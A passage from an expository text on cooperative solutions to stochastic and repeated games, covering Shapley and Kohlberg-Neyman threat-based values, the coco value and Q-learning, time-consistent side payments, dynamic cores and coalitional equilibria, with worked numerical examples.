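*Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Kuhnle, Richley and Perez-Lavin, 2023) gives an example with a banana tree. A tall player can reach 2 bananas alone, or 4 by climbing on the shoulders of either of two short players, who can reach none without the tall player. Each player's share is the average number of bananas they add on arrival, taken over all six orders in which the three could arrive. The tall player arrives first in a third of the orders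 and adds 2. In the rest, a short player is already there and the tall player adds 4, so the tall player's share is (2 + 4 + 4)/3 = 10/3. A short player adds 2 bananas only by arriving second, right after the tall player, which happens in one order out of six, so each short player gets 1/3. With only one short player, the shares would be 3 and 1, so the tall player benefits from competition between the two helpers.

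With two players, the formula gives each of them their own worth plus half of the surplus from working together.

### The procedure for a stochastic game

In a stochastic game, worths depend on the state, and one calculates them for the whole game before dividing anything.

1. Choose a coalition. Treat its members as one player, who can coordinate their choices, and everyone else as a single opponent.
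2. In every round, let the payoff be the total that the coalition's members receive.
3. Solve this zero-sum stochastic game with the one-shot method. Its value from the starting state is the coalition's worth.
4. Repeat this for every other coalition. For the coalition of all players there is no opponent, so one just maximises the total.
5. Put the worths into the Shapley formula.

Parilina writes that L. A. Petrosyan first proposed a way to construct a cooperative version of a stochastic game in 2006, for games on a finite tree. The number of calculations grows quickly with the number of players. Three players require six zero-sum games and one maximisation, and ten players require 1,022 zero-sum games and one maximisation.

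### When a single round is enough

The procedure has a shortcut if nobody's choices affect the future. Suppose the players face the same stage game in every round, with all payoffs multiplied by the current stake. The stake may grow or vary at random, but no choice affects later stakes, the chance of another round or the options available in it. Let w(S) be the coalition's worth in the stage game at stake 1, and let L be the expected discounted sum of all stakes,

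L = E[s₁ + βs₂ + β²s₃ + …],

where the stake counts as 0 once the game has ended. If L is finite, then

v(S) = L × w(S).

To prove this, suppose that in every round the coalition plays the mixture that secures w(S) at stake 1. It then averages at least w(S) times the current stake, whatever has happened before and whatever the opponents do, so it secures at least L × w(S) over the whole game. The opponents can keep the coalition from averaging more by playing their own best mixture from the stage game in every round. The coalition of all players has no opponents, so it picks the highest total each time.

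Every term in the Shapley formula is a difference between two worths, so the shares also grow by the factor L.

For example, suppose two players can each join a venture or stay out. If both join, they earn 4 coins between them. If either stays out, player 2 earns 1 coin and player 1 earns nothing. The stage-game worths are 0 for player 1, 1 for player 2 and 4 for both, which gives shares of 1.5 and 2.5. If the stake grows by half each round and play continues with probability 0.4, the growth factor m is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so L = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Multiplying by L gives worths of 0, 2.5 and 10 in the whole game, and shares of 3.75 and 6.25.

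The stage game can change from round to round, as long as the players cannot influence how it changes. One then multiplies each round's shares by that round's expected discounted stake and adds up the results.

### When a player controls the next stake

Now suppose the venture takes place in the second of two rounds, payoffs are not discounted, and player 1 can influence the stake. In round 1 she can either take 1 coin, which leaves the stake at 1, or take nothing, which raises it to 5. Player 2 gets 1 coin in round 1 either way. The table shows what each coalition can secure over both rounds for each choice.

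| Player 1's choice in round 1 | Player 1 alone | Player 2 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 1 coin, next stake is 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Takes nothing, next stake is 5 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 20 = 21 |

On her own, player 1 takes the coin, so she is worth 1. Player 2 on his own is worth only 2, because player 1 is his opponent and keeps the stake low. Together they raise the stake and earn 21. The Shapley value splits the surplus of 21 − 1 − 2 = 18 equally, so player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets 11.

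Treating the rounds separately gives a different answer. The players raise the stake to 5, and the Shapley value of round 2 is then 7.5 for player 1 and 12.5 for player 2. Adding their round-1 payoffs of 0 and 1 gives totals of 7.5 and 13.5.

These shares would be right if player 1 had no choice in round 1 and the stake always rose to 5. The worths would then be 0, 6 and 21. But player 1 can withhold the higher stake, which gains her 1 coin and reduces what player 2 can secure by 4. The Shapley value gives her half the sum of these amounts, which is the missing 2.5 coins.

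### Threats that hurt the player who makes them

Player 2's worth is 2 if we assume that player 1 will do whatever hurts him most. That is reasonable here, since player 1 prefers to take the coin anyway when she is on her own. In other games, the same assumption gives players credit for threats that would seriously harm them if they carried them out.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, illustrate this with the following one-round game.

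| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 can secure 1 by playing Top. Player 2 can secure nothing, because player 1 might play Bottom. Together they can earn 6, so the Shapley value is 3.5 for player 1 and 2.5 for player 2. This credits player 1 with the benefits of both Top and Bottom, although she can play only one of them.

Suppose player 1 would also lose a coin after Bottom and Left. Carrying out her threat would then hurt her more, but all three worths and the shares would stay the same. Shapley acknowledged in 1953 that coalition worths do not distinguish threats that damage only the other side from threats that damage both.

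Kohlberg and Neyman prefer a value that John Harsanyi proposed in 1963, building on work by Nash. It replaces the coalition's guaranteed total with its threat power,

δ(S) = the largest guaranteed difference between the total for S and the total for everyone else.

This is again the value of a two-player zero-sum game, but one in which a coalition that hurts its opponents must count its own losses too. For the coalition of all players, δ is the highest total they can earn. If two players can earn at most s together, and player 1's threat power is δ, their shares are

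(s + δ)/2 and (s − δ)/2.

In the table above, the differences are −4 and −2 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row. Player 1 plays Bottom and secures a difference of 0, so each player gets 3. If she loses a coin when they play Bottom and Left, the best difference she can secure is −1, so she gets 2.5 and Player 2 gets 3.5.

For n players, let δᵢ,ₖ be the average threat power of all k-player coalitions that include player i. Player i's share is then

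γᵢ = (δᵢ,₁ + δᵢ,₂ + … + δᵢ,ₙ)/n.

The exact case holds for this value too, by the same proof, because threat powers are also multiplied by L when no choice affects the future.

The two values can differ greatly when a player can block everyone else. Suppose a regulator can approve or reject a large number of projects, all at once, each worth 1 coin to its owner. The Shapley value gives the regulator about half of the total. Kohlberg and Neyman's value gives about a quarter, because owners who side with the regulator also lose their projects if the regulator carries out the threat to reject them. Under Kohlberg and Neyman's value, two regulators get about 42% between them if both must approve, and about 8% if either one's approval is enough.

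In a 2017 working paper on the same value, Kohlberg and Neyman add a penalty for blocking. If the regulator expects a penalty equal to a fraction c of the output that a rejection destroys, its share falls from 1/4 to (1 − c)²/4. A penalty of half the lost output cuts the share to about 6%. The regulator's Shapley value would still be about half, whatever the penalty.

### The axioms behind the value

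Kohlberg and Neyman prove that their value is the only one that satisfies five axioms.

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the highest total the players can earn.
- **Symmetry:** two players with identical payoffs and interchangeable choices get the same.
- **Null player:** a player who always gets 0 and whose choices affect nobody gets 0.
- **Additivity:** if the players play two unrelated games at once, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.
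- **Balanced threats:** if every coalition's threat power is 0, including that of all players together, everyone gets 0.

The first four of the five axioms resemble Shapley's conditions but apply directly to the game rather than to a list of coalition worths derived from it. Together, the five axioms imply that no player gets less than they could secure alone.

Kohlberg and Neyman first prove that the shares depend only on the threat powers. For any game G, they construct another game, U, in which each coalition's threat power is the negative of its threat power in G. If the players play both games at once, all threat powers cancel, so everyone gets 0 by the balanced-threats axiom. By additivity, the shares in G must then be the negatives of those in U. The same argument applies to any other game with the same threat powers as G, so it must have the same shares. One can therefore replace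 G with a combination of simple games whose shares follow from the axioms. In one such game, each member of some group gets 1 coin if all of them consent, and nobody gets anything otherwise.

The additivity axiom applies only to unrelated games. In the two-round example, player 1's choice in round 1 changes round 2, so the axiom doesn't justify adding the shares from separate rounds.

### Existence in stochastic games

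*The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2015) extends the value to stochastic games by calculating each coalition's threat power for the whole game. This calculation depends only on the values of two-player zero-sum games, which exist both with discounting, by Shapley's theorem, and without it, by Mertens and Neyman's. So every game with finitely many players, states and choices has exactly one set of shares, provided that the players can pay each other. The calculation does not require an equilibrium of the whole game, so it works even when it is not known whether one exists.

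If we measure payoffs per round, the discounted shares approach the undiscounted ones as players become more patient, because each threat power converges and a share is a weighted average of threat powers. Suppose, for example, that player 1 receives the payoffs of Renault's earlier game, in which only top and left lead to another choice, and player 2 always gets 0. Together they can earn 1 per round, and player 1's threat power is the discounted value, 1/(1 + √λ). When λ = 1/4, this is 2/3, so player 1 gets 5/6 and player 2 gets 1/6 for his cooperation. When λ = 0.01, player 2 gets only about 0.045. His share disappears as λ shrinks to 0, because he can only delay player 1's success, and delay matters little to a patient player.

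Kohlberg and Neyman also cover players who cannot pay each other. They multiply each player's payoffs by a weight and calculate the shares as if payments were possible. These shares count as a solution if the players can achieve them without payments. Suitable weights always exist, but with more than two players there may be several solutions. At least one of them is the limit of discounted solutions.

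### Two players: cooperation plus competition

For two players, a second way of writing the value makes it possible to work one round at a time. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, split a game into a cooperative part, where both players receive the average of their two payoffs, and a competitive part, where each receives their own payoff minus that average. The competitive payoffs sum to zero. A player's coco value (short for "cooperative/competitive") is the highest payoff in the cooperative part plus the player's value in the competitive part. For player 1, this equals (s + δ)/2, as before. Kalai and Kalai found that the main earlier solutions based on threats, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, give the same value when two players can pay each other.

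In round 2 of the two-round example, the coco value is 1.5 for player 1 and 2.5 for player 2 at stake 1, and five times as much at stake 5. We use these amounts as continuation values to get the one-shot game for round 1.

| Player 1's choice in round 1 | One-shot payoffs | Average | Player 1's payoff minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 1 coin, next stake is 1 | 2.5, 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Takes nothing, next stake is 5 | 7.5, 13.5 | 10.5 | −3 |

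If the players cooperate, they choose the higher average, 10.5. If they compete, player 1 would take the coin, which leaves her only 0.5 below the average. So she gets 10.5 − 0.5 = 10, and player 2 gets 10.5 + 0.5 = 11. These are the same shares as in the whole game.

The ordinary Shapley value fails this test. In the same table, player 1 can secure 7.5 by raising the stake and can hold player 2 to 3.5 by not raising it. The joint total is 21, so the Shapley value is 12.5 for her and 8.5 for him. This counts her threat in full, even though carrying it out would cost her 5 coins because she would give up her share of the larger venture.

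The one-shot game also shows when one player should pay the other. Player 1 should get 10 in total, but after raising the stake she can expect only 7.5 from round 2. Player 2 should therefore pay her 2.5 in round 1. If he waits until the stake is 5, she will have given up her threat, and he may want to renegotiate.

The coco value can be computed one round at a time because the sum and the difference of the players' values can be computed separately. The sum comes from a single decision maker's problem, and the difference comes from a zero-sum game. With discounting, Shapley's contraction proof applies to both, so each has exactly one fixed point.

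### Three or more players

The 2010 draft *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* notes that the coco value is harder to define for larger groups, because a zero-sum game with more than two players has no simple minimax value. Kohlberg and Neyman's formula avoids this problem by setting each coalition against everyone else. The formula can produce results that would look odd with two players. Suppose player 1 can either give all four players 1 coin each or lose 1 coin while the other three get nothing. Player 1 never earns more than anyone else but has a value of 1.25, compared with about 0.92 for each of the others.

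There are two ways to analyze a stochastic game. The first, which Kohlberg and Neyman use, is to calculate threat powers for the whole game. The second is to apply their one-round formula to the one-shot game in each state, with the players' shares as continuation values. In a 2026 revision of the paper that describes the banana tree, Chen, Richley and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree for two players but can differ for three.

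The counterexample has a discount factor of 1/2 and only one decision. Player 1 can stay in the first state, where nobody earns anything, or move permanently to a second state. There, players 1 and 3 each gain 1 per round and player 2 loses 2. The payoffs sum to 0 in both states, so the players only have to settle who pays whom.

| Method | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat powers for the whole game | 4/3 | −5/3 | 1/3 |
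| One round at a time | 5/4 | −7/4 | 1/2 |

The results differ because players 1 and 2 can join forces against player 3. In the whole game they can refuse to move forever, which makes player 3's threat power 0. In the one-shot game they refuse for only one round, after which all three players return to their agreed shares. Player 3's share minus the combined shares of the other two is then 1/2 − 5/4 + 7/4 = 1. After discounting, this is worth 1/2 today, so player 3 is in a stronger position than in the whole game.

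In general, shares contain too little information to serve as continuation values. A coalition and the players outside it have threat powers of equal size and opposite sign, so with two players there are only two separate threat powers, player 1's and that of both players together, and one can calculate them from the two shares. With three players there are four, which the three shares cannot determine. The reduction still works if one carries back each coalition's threat power separately and calculates the shares only at the end.

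Chen and colleagues show that each method is the only one to satisfy a certain set of axioms. The whole-game method follows from versions of Kohlberg and Neyman's axioms for stochastic games. The round-by-round method follows from the requirement that the shares in each state be the value of that state's one-shot game. The whole-game method is appropriate if players would stay opponents for the rest of the game after talks broke down, and the round-by-round method is appropriate if they would negotiate again in the next round, since a threat would then last only one round. Chen and colleagues also suggest intermediate methods, in which threats last for a fixed number of rounds.

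The round-by-round method has weaker guarantees. A fixed point always exists with discounting, but Chen and colleagues have proved uniqueness only for games with two players, games with three players and two states, and games that meet a further mathematical condition. The condition held in all their numerical tests, which covered up to four players and eight states, and they conjecture that it always holds. They have not proved that each player gets at least what that player could secure alone.

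### Learning the values

The calculations so far assume that the payoffs and the chances of each next state are known. Q-learning instead estimates values from experience. For every state and combination of choices, the algorithm keeps an estimate of the current payoff plus the discounted continuation value. After each round, it moves the estimate for that state and those choices a little towards the payoff just received plus the discounted value of the next state. With several players, the estimates for each state form the payoff table of a one-shot game, which then needs a rule for turning it into a value for each player.

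Using a Nash equilibrium of the table is risky because there may be several. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved convergence for this approach only under restrictions on the tables that arise during learning. In one of their two test games, it converged consistently even though the tables broke those restrictions. Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013), in *Coco-Q*, used the coco value instead and proved that learning converges for two players. A table has only one coco value, so the algorithm never has to choose between equilibria.

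With more players, solving a separate zero-sum game for each coalition gives the whole-game threat powers, and this method is guaranteed to converge. For the round-by-round method, Chen and colleagues rely mainly on experiments to show convergence. They tested both methods on small games with known rules, calculating the values by repeated iteration. The round-by-round values converged in every game, from several starting points. A method based on correlated equilibria, in which players follow coordinated recommendations, failed to converge in most of the games.

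One of the games is an escape room with three players, in which two must hold a lever so that the third can leave. The one who leaves earns 10 and the other two lose 1 each. Both methods divide the total of 8 equally, so the player who leaves gives each helper about 3.67.

The methods disagree more when the players' positions are unequal. In another game, three players cross a grid to reach their own goals, and player B starts closest. A and C must pay B to wait while they get past. The whole-game method values B's position at 161.6 and the others at 62.0 each, while the round-by-round method gives 185.9 and 49.8. Chen and colleagues find the round-by-round payments easier to justify at each step. In the first round, for example, the round-by-round method has A and C pay B a total of 15.2 for waiting, whereas the whole-game method has B pay 0.2 and A pay 0.1 to C.

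Both methods become slow with many players, because the number of coalitions doubles with each new player. Chen and colleagues also estimate the shares from a random sample of coalitions. In a test with 12 players, they drew 3,000 samples instead of using all 4,096 coalitions. This cut the running time of the whole-game method from 160 to 101 seconds, with a largest error of 0.33, and that of the round-by-round method from 386 to 240 seconds, with a largest error of 0.13.

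They also prove that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the square of the number of players. This guarantee doesn't help with small groups. With two states, payoffs of at most 2 and a discount factor of 1/2, it takes about 290,000 samples to be 95% sure that the whole-game shares for 12 players are within 0.33 of the true values, which is far more samples than there are coalitions. With 30 players it takes about 2 million samples, far fewer than the more than a billion coalitions.

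## Testing whether an agreement lasts when stakes change

A division that every player accepts at the start may not last once play changes their bargaining positions. In the two-round venture of the last section, player 1 is due 10 coins in total, but the Shapley value of round 2 alone gives her only 7.5. Player 2 therefore gains 2.5 coins by renegotiating after player 1 has raised the stake.

An agreement is time-consistent if the players can apply the same rule again at any later point and get the amounts still due.

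### Paying players as their prospects change

According to Parilina's *Principles of Stable Cooperation in Stochastic Games*, Leon Petrosyan introduced time consistency for cooperative games in 1977, and he and N. N. Danilov proposed a remedy in 1979. Under this remedy, each player receives in each round the amount by which the value of their remaining share falls.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
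| Share of the whole game | 10 | 11 |
| Share of round 2 alone | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Due in round 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Earned in round 1 | 0 | 1 |

Player 2 therefore pays 2.5 coins to player 1 in round 1. He has earned only 1 coin by then, so he needs savings or a loan to cover the other 1.5. After that, 7.5 and 12.5 coins are due, and a new negotiation would give the same amounts.

For a stochastic game, let φᵢ(k) be player i's share of everything from state k on, and let q(k′ | k) be the chance that the agreed choices lead to state k′. With discount factor β, the payment to player i in state k is

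pᵢ(k) = φᵢ(k) − β Σ q(k′ | k) φᵢ(k′).

From any state k, a player who receives these payments can expect exactly φᵢ(k) in total. Each round's payments add up to what the players earn in that round, so the players need no outside money. The formula works for any rule that divides the total, not only the Shapley value. *Sustainable cooperation on the hybrid pollution-control game with heterogeneous players* (2025) still uses a schedule of this kind.

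The schedule is especially simple when no choice affects future stakes. In the last section's version of the venture with a growth factor of 0.6, the shares at stake 1 were 3.75 and 6.25. The formula gives payments of 0.4 × 3.75 = 1.5 and 0.4 × 6.25 = 2.5, which are the Shapley values of a single round. The players can therefore divide each round's earnings separately, whatever the current stake.

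Parilina gives an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.99. The cooperative choices favour a different player in each state. The first number in each cell is for player 1.

| State | Earned in the round | Payments after transfers | Shapley value from this state on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 12 | 7.08, 5.92 | 659.02, 493.46 |
| 2 | 8, 2 | 6.08, 3.92 | 657.37, 490.15 |

Player 2 hands over 6.08 whenever play is in state 1, and player 1 hands over 1.92 whenever it is in state 2.

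### When nobody gains by leaving

A time-consistent agreement can still fail if someone does better by abandoning it. Suppose a player or group departs from the agreed choices, keeps what it earns in that round, and then faces everyone else as a single opponent. From the next state on, it can count only on its coalition worth. It has no reason to leave if, in every state, its members' remaining shares add up to at least

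the best it can earn by departing now + β × its expected worth afterward.

In Parilina's example, player 1 could get at most 500 by leaving the agreement in state 1 and 498 by leaving in state 2, far less than by staying. Player 2 could get about 333 by leaving in either state, compared with more than 490 by staying. The test assumes that the others would carry out the punishment even if it hurt them too.

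Parilina adds a condition from David Yeung that protects players if cooperation collapses for some other reason. Whenever it collapses, a player who then plays alone should end up with at least what they could have secured by playing alone from the start. The payment schedule meets this condition in the two-round venture. If cooperation ends after round 1, player 1 keeps her 2.5 coins, more than the 1 she could have secured alone. Player 2 has lost 1.5 coins but can earn 5 alone at the higher stake, so he ends up with 3.5, more than the 2 he could have secured. Without the payment, player 1 would end up with nothing.

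### The core over several rounds

With more than two players, an agreement also has to satisfy every group that could break away. A coalition blocks an outcome if it can do something on its own that all its members prefer. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cooperative Games* defines the core as the set of outcomes that no coalition blocks. When players can pay each other, a division is in the core if the shares add up to the total and every coalition receives at least its worth. In the two-round venture, the core contains every division of the 21 coins that gives player 1 at least 1 and player 2 at least 2.

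If the players cannot influence the stakes or the later games, adding up core divisions of the separate rounds gives a core division of the whole game. Each coalition receives at least its worth in every round, so it receives at least the sum of those worths. If the rounds differ only in their stakes, adding up core divisions gives the entire core, because each coalition's worth in the whole game is its worth in a single round multiplied by the same number.

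When the rounds differ in other ways, the core of the whole game can contain more. Suppose that in round A, player 1 can earn 1 coin with the help of player 2, player 3 or both. In round B, players 2 and 3 can earn 1 coin together, with or without player 1. No other group can earn anything. The core of round A gives the whole coin to player 1, because if player 2 received any of it, players 1 and 3 could do better without him. The core of round B contains every division of the coin between players 2 and 3, with nothing for player 1. Any sum of these divisions gives player 1 exactly 1 coin.

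Over both rounds, however, each pair can earn 1 coin and all three players can earn 2. An equal split of 2/3 each is in the core of the whole game because every pair receives 4/3, more than the 1 coin it could earn alone. Player 1 accepts less in round A than she could demand there because she also gets a share of round B, where the others do not need her.

Whether this division lasts depends on when the players receive their money. If each gets 1/3 per round and round A comes first, players 2 and 3 will leave before round B, since together they can earn 1 coin by leaving but only 2/3 by staying. The players can prevent this by paying player 1 her full 2/3 in round A and the others 1/6 each. Players 2 and 3 then get 1/2 each in round B, and no group gains by leaving for good before either round.

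If round B comes first, player 1 has to pay the others 1/3 of a coin in advance, because she can demand the whole coin in round A. If she has no savings and cannot borrow, an equal division is impossible, and the only stable agreements are those that give her exactly 1 coin in total.

### Agreements that are stable in every round

Kranich, Perea and Peters (2005), in *Core concepts for Dynamic TU Games*, define three cores for a fixed sequence of games. In the classical core, coalitions can leave only at the start of the sequence. The strong sequential core requires that no coalition can gain by leaving at the start of any round and staying away from then on. The schedule that pays player 1 in round A passes this test. The weak sequential core applies the same test only to credible departures, those in which no smaller group would later break away from the coalition that left.

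An example in *A Note on The Weak Sequential Core of Dynamic TU Games* (Habis and Herings, 2010) shows why credibility matters. Two players can earn 1 together in each of two rounds. Alone, player 1 can earn 0.9 in round 1 and nothing in round 2, and player 2 can earn the reverse. Both prefer a steady income, so half each in both rounds would suit them well. But player 2 would leave in round 2 to earn 0.9 alone. No agreement passes the strong test, because any agreement that keeps player 2 in round 2 either gives player 1 too little or leaves both players wanting a steadier income.

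The best the players can do leaves their incomes mostly uneven. For instance, player 1 can take 0.9 in round 1 and 0.1 in round 2, while player 2 takes 0.1 and then 0.9. Both prefer this to taking turns with the whole coin. Yet Kranich, Perea and Peters's original definition still counted taking turns as an agreement that lasts. It ruled out a switch to the better plan because both players would prefer an even steadier one, although the steadier plan would collapse in round 2. Habis and Herings corrected the definition by requiring that any objection to a departure also be credible.

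In these models, the sequence of games is fixed, but Lehrer and Scarsini (2012), in *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games*, let each round's division affect what coalitions can earn in the next. In their fair core, every coalition's shares are worth at least as much over time as what it could earn on its own in the games actually played. A series of divisions that are each in the core of their own round is also in the fair core, but it can be wasteful. In one of their examples, the players earn 1 together in the first round, and can do so again only if they divide it equally. Giving everything to one player is in the core of that round, but it makes every later round worthless.

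Their stable core instead compares what a coalition is still due with what it could earn after leaving. An agreement can pass this test even if no single round has a core division. Suppose any two of three players can claim the whole payoff of a round, so every division gives some pair less than it could claim. The three can still stay together if a pair's earnings would fall quickly after it left. Lehrer and Scarsini's credible core also requires that a departing coalition's own plan be safe from further credible departures.

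In *Cooperative Markov decision processes*, Avrachenkov, Cottatellucci and Maggi (2013) combine payment schedules with the core in games with changing states. They give conditions under which a schedule is time-consistent, satisfies what they call greedy players, and gives the players more reason to stay together as the game goes on.

### When agreements last only one round

A group that leaves an agreement may want to return to it later. In the three-player example, players 1 and 2 receive 5/6 between them in round A but could earn 1 by leaving out player 3. If they could do that and still collect their payments in round B, they would gain 1/6.

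Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, study departures by coalitions whose members can act together in the current round but cannot commit to what they will do later. All players share a plan for what happens next, which can depend on who departed and how. The plan is a perfect coalitional equilibrium if, after every history, no coalition can make all its members better off by departing from it for one round. This condition is the core test applied to the one-shot game whose payoffs are current payoffs plus continuation values.

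The two-round venture can pass this test without a binding agreement about round 2. At stake 5, player 2 can earn 5 alone, so any division of the 20 coins that gives him at least 5 is stable in that round. The players can plan to give him 12.5 coins if he has paid player 1 her 2.5 coins and 5 if he has not, with the rest going to player 1. Withholding the payment would then leave him with a total of 6 coins instead of 11. If player 1 takes the coin in round 1 instead of raising the stake, the players can plan to give her nothing in round 2.

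Ali and Liu's main example has three possible roommates and a room for two, with a new choice every month. The monthly payoffs are as follows.

| | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bella | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| Carol | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

No arrangement is stable if the game lasts only one month. If Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both rather share with each other. But suppose everyone expects that if Bella and Carol do so, Ann and Carol will share from the next month on. Bella would gain 1 now and lose 1 in every later month, so she refuses if the discount factor is at least 1/2. Ann and Bella might then want to break up the new arrangement, but Ann refuses for the same reason, since under the plan she would be alone afterward.

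Ali and Liu keep the stakes constant. If every payoff instead grows in proportion to the stake, the growth factor m replaces the discount factor, as it does when a single player departs. A temporary rise in the stake makes the plan harder to sustain. If this month's payoffs are three times those of later months, Bella gains 3 by departing, and the discount factor must be at least 3/4 to stop her.

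### What patient players can sustain

Ali and Liu prove that, when players are patient, departures by groups are usually not much harder to prevent than departures by individuals. If no two players' payoffs always rise and fall together, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. A coalition departs only if all its members agree, so making one member unwilling is enough to stop it. The plan names a scapegoat in each coalition, punishes that player as if they had acted alone, and leaves the rest unpunished.

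This fails when the members' interests are identical. Suppose two players each get 1 if they coordinate on a particular pair of choices, and 0 otherwise. Any punishment would hurt both, so they would agree to skip it and coordinate instead. The only perfect coalitional equilibrium is to coordinate in every round.

For the same reason, the grim plan for the repeated prisoner's dilemma fails the test. During the punishment, the players could agree to cooperate for one round and earn 3 each instead of 1, without making their future any worse. To pass, a punishment has to treat the players differently. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, a plan can require the player who defected to cooperate for one round while the other defects, after which both cooperate again. The player who collects 5 in the punishment round has no reason to call it off. This plan works if m is at least 2/3.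 When players cannot depart together, the grim plan works if m is at least 1/2.

### Why secret payments change the answer

Payments within a coalition let a player who gains compensate one who loses, but they may not unite the members if everyone can see them, because the plan can then use them to choose the scapegoat. Ali and Liu illustrate this with a firm that earns 10 per round by buying from either of two suppliers, who have no costs. In a single round, the core gives the firm all 10, because it can always switch to the other supplier if one demands a share.

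If the discount factor is 2/3, the players can sustain a division that gives the firm 4 and each supplier 3. Suppose the firm and one supplier exclude the other supplier. If the firm keeps at least 4 that round, everyone returns to the core division forever. The supplier that joined the firm then gets at most 6 now and nothing later, which is less than the discounted total of 9 it would get by staying in the agreement. If the firm keeps less than 4, the plan continues as before, so the firm loses money.

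If the other supplier cannot see how they divided the 10, the plan must treat these cases the same way. If it always returns to the core division, the firm can give its partner all 10 coins, more than the 9 the partner would otherwise receive. The firm then gets nothing now but 10 in every later round, for a discounted total of 20 instead of 12. Both gain, and no other plan can prevent such deals. Ali and Liu prove that a coalition able to pay its members secretly always receives at least the total it could secure as a single player, however patient everyone is. The firm and either supplier must therefore receive 10 between them, which is possible only in the core.

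The proof treats the coalition as one player. If the coalition could gain overall from a long series of departures, it could also gain from a single departure at some point, and secret payments let every member share that gain. *Conventions and Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2020) calls this the one-shot coalitional deviation principle. A growing stake does not change the result as long as m is below 1, because the stake multiplies the coalition's gains and losses alike.

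The same reasoning applies to pay secrecy. In Ali and Liu's model of a labour market with identical workers, private wages give each worker about what the last worker hired adds to the total. Suppose the first three workers hired add 10, 9 and 2, and a fourth would add 1. Each worker then gets between 1 and 2, and the firms keep at least 15 of the 21. If they added 10, 9 and 8, and a fourth would add 7, each would get between 7 and 8, and the firms would keep at most 6 of the 27. With public wages and enough patience, either side could collude to take nearly everything. Workers therefore have more to gain from public wages in the first market, and firms in the second.
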